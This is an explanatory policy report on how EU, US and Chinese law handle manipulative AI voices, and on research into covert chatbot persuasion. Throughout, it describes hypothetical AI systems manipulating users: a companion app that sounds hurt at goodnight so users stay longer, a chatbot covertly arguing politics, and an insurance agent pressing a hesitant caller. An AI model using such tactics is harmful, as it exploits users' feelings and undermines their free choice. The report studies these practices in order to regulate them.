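Effects that look large in an experiment often shrink in ordinary life, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot platform and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get to know it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users got the ordinary chatbot, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the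 end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were roughly 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

Part of the gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after three weeks. Exposure was also low, since the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did encounter it changed their views little, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument.

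The platform offered a voice mode, but the researchers didn't vary the voice, so their results apply to tone only by analogy. The chatbot was limited mainly by needing an opening to make a political argument. The analogy is weak here because a tone of voice accompanies everything a system says. A companion app, for example, can sound hurt every time a user says goodnight. The insurance call resembles the open conversation because its whole purpose is to persuade, although the woman can hang up.

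Repetition might also make a manipulative voice less effective. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A man who hears the same hurt-sounding goodnight for a month may feel guiltier each time, or he may start to find it ridiculous. Nobody seems to have tested which happens.

### Which rules have evidence behind them

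A general rule against expressive synthetic voices has little support. It would assume that expressive voices influence people more than plain ones, and usually for the worse. The diagnosis experiment found no difference between a human-like voice and a flat one, and the four-week trial gave no clear sign that an engaging voice was worse for people than a neutral one. The rule would also not cover the authoritative voice, which is not especially emotional but had the largest effect on shoppers in the Mandarin study.

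The case for a parity rule is better, though it rests more on the Mandarin experiment, where a change of style moved people towards the option the designer wanted, than on the disputed experiment with "Decline". The Mandarin result supports the broader version of the rule, which covers any delivery that favours one option, including differences in pace and loudness. There is little evidence that uneven delivery does harm, but the rule would also impose little burden, because a company has no obvious honest reason to sound authoritative about one option and bored by the other.

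The evidence is strongest for a rule against pleading with users who want to leave. Pleading had a large effect in randomised experiments and is common in real products. The experiments tested words, however, so they support a rule on how products behave when users say goodbye, but not yet a rule on tone. A rule against impersonation with cloned voices does not need proof that tone persuades, because the fraud depends on who the victim thinks is calling.

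A fairly simple experiment could settle whether a hurt-sounding goodnight keeps users from leaving. The experimenter would randomly assign users to hear "All right, goodnight" in an ordinary or a hurt voice, check with a separate panel that the second voice sounds hurt, and record who stays. Suppose 10% of people stay after the ordinary version and 15% after the hurt one. The experiment would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is far more than the 36 in the Mandarin study, but a popular app could easily reach that many. A companion app company that tests its designs may already have the answer, and a regulator with the power to demand internal test results could ask for it.

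## The EU ban on manipulative AI techniques

In the European Union, the result of that experiment could help determine whether an AI system may legally say goodnight in a hurt-sounding voice. Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, bans a few practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting some vulnerable groups. Both bans apply to the companies that supply an AI system and to the organisations that use it.

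The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the fullest explanation of these bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). It published the guidelines in draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect, and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

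### The four conditions

The Commission divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions. An authority must establish all of them, along with a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm:

1. Someone markets the AI system in the EU, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of "materially distorting" behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
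4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques. Critics called the draft unclear and too weak, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques.

### Hidden audio, mood and imitation

The AI Act does not define "subliminal technique". The European Commission's examples include spoken messages played at low volume or masked by other sounds, and sounds too quiet for anyone to hear. A companion app that whispered "stay with me" beneath its own speech would fit these examples and would also fall under the older broadcasting bans.

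Other examples go well beyond hidden messages. They include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing to stop people noticing another, and distorting people's sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent. The Commission treats a technique as subliminal if people remain unaware of its influence, of how it works or of its effects on their decisions. On that reading, a voice's tone can be a subliminal technique even when the listener hears every word clearly, because he doesn't realise how the tone is affecting him. A court might think this stretches the Act's phrase "beyond a person's consciousness". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban isn't limited to techniques that influence decisions. The Commission's guidelines also mention the forming of values and opinions.

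A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, often by exploiting a bias or a moment of weakness. The Commission gives the example of background audio that makes users anxious enough to change their behaviour. According to the Act's preamble, the ban can also protect people who notice the influence but cannot resist it. This helps the man with the companion app, who might know that a company designed the hurt voice and still feel guilty.

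The ban can apply even if no one intended the manipulation. A system can learn to manipulate from its training data, or from training that rewards it for whatever people respond to. The Commission makes an exception for incidental behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. Generative speech varies from one reading to the next, so the exception would probably cover a company whose synthetic voice occasionally sounds hurt by chance, if the company tests for this.

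Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative in a synthetic voice to run scams, much like the call to the father in the third test case. Fraud law already covers the scammer. Article 5 also bans marketing such a system, so an authority could act against its seller before anyone loses money. The ban would be harder to apply to a general voice-cloning service, because it has honest uses and its provider can point to safeguards.

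Only the ban on hidden audio is clearly a rule about form. Whether a technique is manipulative depends on what the system does to people, as under a conduct rule, and whether it is deceptive usually depends on what the message says.

### How the ban becomes a rule about harm

Under the FCC's 1974 policy, a hidden message is deceptive whether or not it works. Article 5(1)(a) bans a subliminal technique only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If the whispered "stay with me" has no effect on anyone, as the evidence from self-help tapes suggests, it would be unlikely to cause such harm and so would not break the rule, even though the company clearly meant to influence its users. The European Commission even allows a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

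The Commission considers it enough that a technique is likely to impair people's decisions substantially, a standard it borrows from EU consumer law. On this reading, an authority doesn't have to show that the technique has already changed anyone's behaviour. The authority normally assesses the effect on the average member of the group that the system targets, but it can assess the effect on a particular person if the system tailors its manipulation to individuals. A court could be stricter, because the Act itself refers to "causing" people to take a decision.

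Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission's factors for judging it include severity, the number of victims, their vulnerability and how long the harm lasts. Brief and reversible effects count for less unless they happen often. The effect on each individual must be material even when many people are affected, so a trick that wastes one minute of each of a million users' time would probably not qualify.

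There are good reasons for these conditions. Breaking Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission argues for a narrow reading of bans this severe. Without a harm condition, the ban might cover the soundtrack of a horror game, or the fake scam emails that employers use to train staff. The condition also means lawmakers don't have to predict every technique, because a new vocal technique can fall under the ban without an amendment if it is manipulative and seriously hurts people.

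The drawback is that violations are hard to prove. If the man with the companion app stayed up late for months, started missing work and became depressed, an authority would have to show that the tone of the goodnights kept him on the app and that staying on it led to his illness. The Commission concedes that psychological harm is hard to measure, and it does not hold a provider responsible for outside causes the provider could not foresee. The company could reply that the man was already lonely, and even the four-week ChatGPT trial could not rule out that explanation for its heavy users. By comparison, the FCC fined Wohl and Burkman for their robocalls without having to prove any harm.

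The words "reasonably likely" make the ban easier to enforce, because an authority can act before anyone falls ill. It then needs evidence of what the voice would probably do, but EU product safety law lets it demand a company's documents and data, so it would not have to rely on published research.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to choose for themselves. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason, as ordinary persuasion often does. Manipulation is usually covert, exploits psychological weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Advertising is not manipulative in itself.

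Consent can determine whether a technique is manipulative. In the Commission's view, a language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if learners know about them and freely agree. Openness also matters when a system analyses emotions. A company that analyses its customers' emotions with their knowledge, to give them better support, is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it does so secretly to offer products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

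The Commission's criteria all lead to the same conclusion in its own examples, but they might not in the case of the goodnight. Suppose the company explains at sign-up that the voice expresses emotion, including sadness when users leave, and the man likes the idea and agrees. The practice is open and consensual, but the company still profits from his lost sleep. The Commission does not say which criterion prevails.

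It also calls for a persuasive AI system to explain its objectives and how it works, which human salespeople are not usually expected to do. An AI insurance agent that sounded sympathetic on a call without explaining why would fall short of this standard, but the call would not be illegal under Article 5 unless significant harm was likely.

### Vulnerable listeners

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not the use of any particular technique. An authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats these groups as less able to protect themselves.

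The ban may be much easier to apply to a companion app when the user is a child. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotions in its interactions with children and fosters unhealthy attachment. If the user who says goodnight were 13, an authority would have a far better case. The insurance call could also fall under this ban if the agent exploited an elderly woman's reduced cognitive capacity to sell her cover she didn't need.

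The Commission reasons that anyone can feel lonely, so loneliness alone is not a specific social or economic situation, although exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a). Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, so a woman whom a flood had left deep in debt might qualify, but one who was merely upset about the flood probably would not.

### The goodnight and the consent prompt

The table applies the disputed conditions of Article 5(1)(a) to the companion app that sounds hurt when a user leaves and to the voice assistant that hurries the word "Decline". It assumes that both users are healthy adults.

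| Condition | Hurt-sounding goodnight | Hurried "Decline" |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met | Arguable |
| Objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Met if the company wanted to keep him talking and the effect is substantial | Doubtful |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | Doubtful, and not met by a single goodnight | Fails in most cases |

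The man knows he can close the app, so the company could argue that his decision to stay was informed. But the European Commission thinks an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system may affect one's behaviour, and he may not know that the company chose the tone to keep him there. If he does know, an authority would have to argue that he could not resist the tone.

The main obstacle to applying the ban is its requirement of significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a companion app uses emotional cues to make users dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. Another app is human-like and engaging but remains lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, though the two might sound identical. Repeated goodnights could add up to significant harm, but the four-week trial offers little evidence of it.

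It is easier to argue that the consent prompt uses a manipulative technique than that it has the effects the ban requires. Saying "Decline" hurriedly resembles misdirection, but Leschanowsky and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that it changes what people choose. Even if it does, agreeing to share one's fitness goals is unlikely to cause significant harm, though sharing medical history might, for instance if it reached an employer.

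### Voices that listen for emotion

A synthetic voice can express emotion and adapt to the listener. The insurance agent in the first test case starts to sound urgent when the woman hesitates. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice but not the words of a written message.

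The woman is a customer, so the agent does not break this ban. The Commission gives the example of a call centre, which may not use voice recognition to track whether its employees are angry but may use it on callers. Systems that infer emotions outside work and education count as high-risk under the Act and are subject to other requirements. Secretly using one to choose when to press the woman would also be evidence of manipulation under Article 5(1)(a), though an authority would still have to show significant harm.

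The ban on inferring emotions is strict at work. An office assistant that detected frustration in an employee's voice and softened its own would normally break it, even if the employer meant well, because the Commission does not accept general wellbeing as a medical reason for an exemption. The Commission does allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect the employee's assessment, promotion or working relationship. An assistant that sounded disappointed without analysing the employee's feelings would not break the ban, which does not cover expressing emotions.

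The boundary of emotion recognition may be hard to draw in practice. According to the Commission, noticing that someone has raised her voice is not emotion recognition, but concluding from it that she is angry is. An agent that simply speeds up after two seconds of silence therefore probably isn't inferring emotion. It is less clear whether a model recognises emotion if it turns incoming speech directly into a reply and sounds gentler when the speaker is upset, without labelling the emotion.

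The Act's preamble gives the weak scientific basis for inferring emotions as one reason for the ban. The same weakness would also make it hard for a regulator to prove that a synthetic voice sounded hurt.

### Enforcement so far

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the fines took effect only on 2 August 2025. National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case crosses borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and the authorities in other countries, and the Commission can decide whether the practice is illegal.

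Member states had to name their authorities by the day the fines took effect, and several, including Germany, missed the deadline. The German government chose the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Its guidance, *Prohibited practices*, lists the same cumulative conditions as the Commission's guidelines. No authority had announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether any has opened a case since.

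### The Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law can cover manipulation that does not meet the harm condition. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already bans misleading and aggressive business practices without requiring significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing it with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state.

Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, as described in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act contains a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.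 The Digital Services Act defines an interface as any software, so a voice assistant should count if the new law uses the same definition.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would make some designs illegal in all circumstances. Dolejš (2026), in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that its blacklist has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, meaning designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make. One of these dark patterns is presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. A voice that says "Decline" in a disappointed tone arguably does this, but one that says it 20% faster probably doesn't. To act against the faster voice, an authority would have to rely on the general ban and show that the prompt was likely to manipulate people. The Commission could later add a vocal trick to the blacklist without a new law.

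The proposal might do more to protect the man with the companion app. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. Using a hurt-sounding voice that is likely to keep him talking could therefore be illegal even if it did not make him ill. The proposal also recognises vulnerability caused by personal circumstances serious enough to impair judgement, which might include severe loneliness.

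Companion apps also raise the problem of business models that depend on keeping people engaged. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that such models predictably lead to manipulative and addictive design. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling and daily streaks, while a separate proposal, the KIDS Act, would ban them for children. Ströbele Romero reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026) that EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the difference by saying that many adults like streaks for exercise or language learning. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants such features off by default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens, fears that users will face another round of cookie banners.

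Ströbele Romero's list of features does not include emotional voices, though the Commission could add more. An off switch would let people who enjoy an expressive companion keep it. But someone who feels guilty about saying goodnight to an app might feel just as guilty about switching off its emotional voice.

The proposal is still far from becoming law. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position when the Commission published it. Companies would have 12 months to comply after it enters into force, and the Commission could then fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

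## Disclosure and conduct rules for human-like AI

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal, but lawmakers have already passed narrower rules for AI that sounds human. Some require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine. Others, mostly written for companion chatbots, restrict how a system may treat its users. One, which takes effect in January 2027, targets chatbots that act abandoned when a child tries to leave. Disclosure rules, like the telephone voice rule, apply because a machine is speaking, but they require only a short statement and don't restrict the rest of the conversation.

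### Article 50 of the AI Act

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU amended the Act and postponed some of its deadlines, but not those for these duties, according to the law firm COBALT. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 50(1) requires a company that supplies an AI system meant to talk directly with people to design it so that they know it is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give the details. A voice product should say at the start that it is AI. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant". An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, and every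 system must confirm that it is AI when someone asks.

The duty to disclose does not apply if it is obvious that the speaker is a machine. The European Commission (2026) lists vocal tone as one factor in deciding this, since a robotic voice reveals that the speaker is a machine. But it wants to limit the exception to cases with almost no doubt, and it rules it out for systems open to the public if children or other vulnerable people may be misled. A company selling to everyone therefore can't avoid the notice by making its product sound like a robot. Although tone can affect whether a company must give notice, Article 50 does not limit how sad or urgent a voice may be.

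A system could rush through its "I'm an AI" notice, as the voice assistant in the fourth test case rushes through "Decline". Article 50 requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, which a regulator could read as covering pace. The comparative standard for drug advertisements would be more precise, since it would require the notice to be at least as easy to follow as the sales pitch.

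Article 50(3) also requires companies that use emotion recognition to disclose it. If the insurance agent analyzes the woman's voice for signs of worry, the insurer must tell her so when the call begins. She might find that more off-putting than learning that the agent is a machine.

### Announcements on the telephone

California already required a live person to introduce an automated call, say what it was about and ask whether the recipient agreed to hear the recording. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2905* (2024) also requires the person to say whether the message uses an artificial voice, defined as one "generated or significantly altered using artificial intelligence".

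The words "significantly altered" cover a scammer speaking through voice-conversion software, whom the FCC's test of whether a person is speaking may miss. They could also cover a recording of a real actor that software has made to sound more sympathetic. But the law applies only to calls from an "automatic dialing-announcing device", which the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2024) describes as equipment that stores or generates phone numbers and can play a prerecorded message to them. An AI agent that composes its sentences during the call arguably plays no prerecorded message.

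The law also fits awkwardly with *Howard*, which binds federal courts in California. A caller who obeys the state law opens with a live person, so under *Howard* the federal voice rule may not apply to the call. The person called still has some protection, because the live caller must ask for her consent.

The FCC proposed a broader disclosure duty in August 2024, six months after its ruling on AI voices. Callers would have had to tell people when a call was AI-generated, and to mention AI when asking for consent to such calls. The proposed definition, as quoted by the National Law Review, covered any technology used "to artificially generate a voice or text" for an outbound call. That would have included conversational agents whether or not their speech counted as prerecorded.

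The FCC does not appear to have turned the proposal into a rule, and its later proposals have mostly addressed other matters. In October 2025 the commissioners voted unanimously to consider deleting or simplifying several TCPA rules, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*. In April 2026 they proposed stricter duties for the phone companies that first accept a call, and Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, complained that some of these companies were not vetting their customers. Neither step would require callers to tell listeners whether a voice is synthetic.

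### What happens when the caller admits to being a machine

The best-known evidence on disclosure comes from a field experiment at a financial services company in Asia. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from human workers or from a chatbot with a synthetic voice. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a machine, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by over 79%. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment as the first large-scale one on AI sales.

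Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curter and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The chatbot followed the same script either way, so disclosure changed how people judged it but not what it offered. Disclosure may not have improved their decisions, because a good loan is no worse when software sells it. The stronger argument for disclosure is that so many people evidently cared whether the caller was human.

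The size of the drop in sales also gives companies a strong reason to hide that the caller is a machine, or at least to delay disclosing it. Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less when the chatbot identified itself later in the call. This supports Article 50's requirement that the notice come no later than the first interaction.

The drop in purchases that Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, when customers were told they were talking to a chatbot, may not last. The drop was smaller among customers with previous experience of AI, and far more people have that experience now. Customers who thought a machine would be less knowledgeable may have been right about chatbots then, but they would have less reason to think so today.

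Labels seem to have much less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

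The two results are compatible. A reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a person deciding whether to borrow money over the phone also has to decide whether to trust the caller and stay on the line. Readers of the labelled message also already had it in front of them, while the customers in Luo's study could hang up as soon as they heard the disclosure.

People can dislike AI outreach and still be willing to take part in it. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) told 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about a conversation that a political campaign was planning. Some read that a human campaigner would conduct it, others that a chatbot would. In both countries, people rated the chatbot version as less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and thought worse of the organisation behind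 it. Willingness to take part was the only one of six measures on which the chatbot did not do consistently worse. Nobody in the experiment talked to a campaigner or a chatbot, so it measured disapproval, not persuasion.

A label also can't remove a persuasive advantage that doesn't depend on concealment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI systems beat coached elite debaters by 4.1 percentage points at changing opinions, but the gap disappeared when the AI had to match human reply length and speed. Its normal replies averaged 294 words, which would take about two minutes to say aloud, so a spoken agent probably loses some of this advantage whether or not it discloses that it is an AI.

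### Why a notice weakens in a long relationship

A notice that a voice is AI works by correcting a false belief. If a listener thinks there is a probability p that she is talking to a human, a truthful notice can lower that probability by at most p, which happens when she fully believes it. p may be close to 1 for someone who answers a human-sounding sales call, but it is already close to 0 for someone who installed a companion app and has talked to it for months.

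His attachment does not depend on thinking the app is human, just as people can cry over a character in a film. People in the four-week trial knew they were talking to ChatGPT, and those who heard an engaging voice still talked the longest.

Repetition also weakens notices. The European Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases and warns that too many lead to "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing them. It still thinks AI companions and other risky uses, such as insurance advice, will probably need periodic reminders. These concerns conflict in companion apps, where reminders are most needed and users have heard them most often.

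A reminder might help if it told the man something he did not know. He already knows he is talking to an AI, but the notice "This voice is set to sound sad when you leave, because users then stay longer" might change how he hears the goodnight. None of the notices described here has to include that information, and a rule requiring it would be hard to enforce against a system that had learned the behaviour in training without anyone choosing it.

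### Laws on companion chatbots

Several legislatures have written rules specifically for AI companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as a system with "adaptive, human-like responses" that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes customer service bots. It also excludes smart speakers, unless they sustain a relationship or give responses "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". That condition is the closest the law comes to regulating tone, since an expressive voice might bring a smart speaker under the law.

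An operator must say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. None of these duties concerns tone. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people using the product, but legislators removed that provision. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

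New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, for adults as well as children. Someone who talks to the app for 40 minutes would hear the notice only once, at the start.

In 2026, Washington State went further with a law that requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. Examples in the law include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account, and giving excessive praise to foster attachment. Oregon passed a law with similar protections for minors. Both laws take effect in January 2027.

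China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating, and that engage users emotionally through text, images, audio or video. It required providers to let users leave easily, to stop promptly when asked, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health.

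| Rule | Main duty | Does it reach tone of voice? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Only in deciding whether the notice is needed |
| California AB 2905 | Have a live caller announce an artificial voice | No |
| California SB 243 | Give notices and keep a suicide protocol | Only in deciding whether a smart speaker is covered |
| New York companion law | Repeat the notice every three hours | No |
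| Washington companion law | Prevent listed manipulative techniques with minors | Arguably, if a voice simulates distress |
| China's draft measures | Let users leave and do not manipulate them | Arguably, under the ban on manipulation |

Washington's list can apply to voice without mentioning it, because a system can simulate abandonment by saying "goodnight" in a hurt voice as well as by saying "please don't leave me." An operator's lawyers would probably argue that legislators had written messages in mind, since the known examples come from text chats.

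### Enforcement so far

The disclosure and companion rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record. Article 50 had applied for four months by early December 2026, and no authority appears to have announced a fine under it. Washington's and Oregon's lists can't lead to cases until 2027.

The main American investigation began before most of these laws took effect. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test and monitor effects on children and teenagers, how they approve characters, and how they make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The study could be slow, since a comparable FTC study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and did not produce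 its report until September 2024.

Still, the inquiry could obtain evidence that outside researchers can't, such as a company's own comparisons of different farewells. Its questions focus mostly on children, though, so it may produce little evidence about lonely adults.

Authorities have meanwhile relied on older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025 over its legal basis for using people's data and its lack of age checks. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under consumer protection law, among other claims. Neither case depended on how a voice sounded. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for the AI Act to explicitly acknowledge the psychological damage done by dependency and emotional manipulation, and for substantive limits on manipulative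 interactions with minors.

### The goodnight and the cloned daughter

The companion app in the second test case could comply with every disclosure rule and still sound hurt. It would tell the man it was an AI when he first used it, remind him periodically, and confirm it if he asked. SB 243 would require even less, because no reasonable person who installed a companion app would be misled about what it was.

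Washington's list describes the goodnight almost exactly, but it protects minors and the man is an adult. A 15-year-old user would have a plausible case. China's draft rule about leaving would not help him much, since the app says goodnight and lets him go. A Chinese regulator would have to treat the tone as manipulation and would need some evidence that it harmed him.

Extending Washington's rule to adults would protect more users, but adults have a stronger claim than children to choose a companion that says it misses them. Some people use these apps to act out stories with quarrels and tearful partings. A rule could require companies to leave such behaviour off unless an adult turns it on. This would work better than the off switch for addictive features in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, because users would not have to switch off a voice that sounded upset about it.

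A disclosure would be far more valuable to the father in the third test case, because the fraud depends entirely on his believing that he is hearing his daughter. It is also the notice he is least likely to get, because a swindler will not announce that the voice is cloned.

Article 50(4) requires people who publish or use deep fakes professionally to label them. The European Commission counts the cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters as a deep fake, but not the replicated voice of a fictional character in an audiobook if nobody is deceived about the narrator. Purely personal use is exempt, so a daughter with motor neurone disease could call her father in her own cloned voice without a label. A fraudster who made a living from cloned-voice calls could not claim the exemption.

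The companies that supply the software are easier to regulate. Article 50(2) requires them to mark synthetic audio in a way that machines can detect, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A phone could in principle check a call for such a mark and warn the father, but only if the mark survived the compression of a phone line and the swindler used a tool that added one. The duty also covers free and open-source systems, but someone running an old copy at home can ignore it.

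Companion laws do not apply to the call, because the swindler is not offering a relationship that the father might try to leave. A conduct rule that did apply would forbid impersonating a real person to obtain money, but fraud law already forbids that, whether the voice is synthetic or human.

### Examples instead of acoustic limits

Washington's method avoids some of the difficulties of a rule about sound. A ban on pretending to feel abandoned when a user wants to leave needs no limit on pitch or volume. The same tone stays legal in an audiobook, and a designer can't get around the ban by raising the pitch slightly.

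It also allows evidence other than measurements of the audio. An instruction to "sound disappointed when the user says goodbye" would be strong evidence of a breach, as would a test in which the company compared farewells and chose the one that kept people in the conversation longest.

If a company leaves no such record, an enforcer has to decide whether the voice simulates distress, and listeners disagree about that. Suppose the enforcer plays each recorded goodnight to five people and flags it if at least four hear hurt. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, single listeners identified the intended emotion about 66% of the time. If each panellist independently recognised a hurt voice at that rate, the panel would flag about 45% of the hurt recordings. If each also misheard an ordinary goodnight as hurt 10% of the time, the panel would wrongly flag about one ordinary recording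 in 2,000. In a sample of 20 goodnights from one app, the enforcer could expect about nine flags if the voice was hurt and almost certainly none if it was not.

However, real listeners' mistakes are not independent. A naturally husky voice may sound sad to all five, so she should compare the goodnights with ordinary sentences in the same voice. Emotion is also easier to recognize in acted recordings than in commercial voices, so 66% may be too high. Still, a panel judging a batch of recordings is much more reliable than one person judging one goodnight, and if a rule covers only farewells, the enforcer knows which recordings to collect.

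Washington's list of manipulative techniques has gaps that an acoustic limit would not have. In the farewell experiments, people stayed largely out of curiosity or anger. An app that says "Before you go, I found out something about you" in a cheerful voice simulates no distress, guilt or abandonment. The list is only illustrative, so Washington's general description of manipulative techniques might still cover that message. But then the dispute is again about what counts as manipulation, and the company has less warning of what the law forbids.

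Because the law names feelings, critics could also object, based on *Cohen*, that the state has banned a sentiment. The state would answer that it was protecting children from a sales technique, and that an operator may still have its chatbot discuss loneliness at any other point in the conversation.

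## What content-focused online safety laws do with a voice

Washington's list of manipulative techniques covers one kind of product and protects only minors. General online safety laws apply to far more services and carry much larger fines, but most of their duties concern harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, reports in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children in Britain are more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that both groups use them for companionship.

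### What triggers each law

The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where users share material with one another, such as social networks and dating apps. Every such service must reduce the risk that people use it for illegal activity, and must remove illegal content when it appears (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Services that children are likely to use must also keep them away from legal but harmful material, such as posts promoting self-harm or eating disorders. The government dropped a similar duty for adults while the bill was in Parliament, so the Act protects adults mainly from illegal content.

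The Act regulates some design. When a company assesses the risks to children, it must consider features that affect how much they use the service, such as videos that play automatically. Most of the company's resulting duties still concern content.

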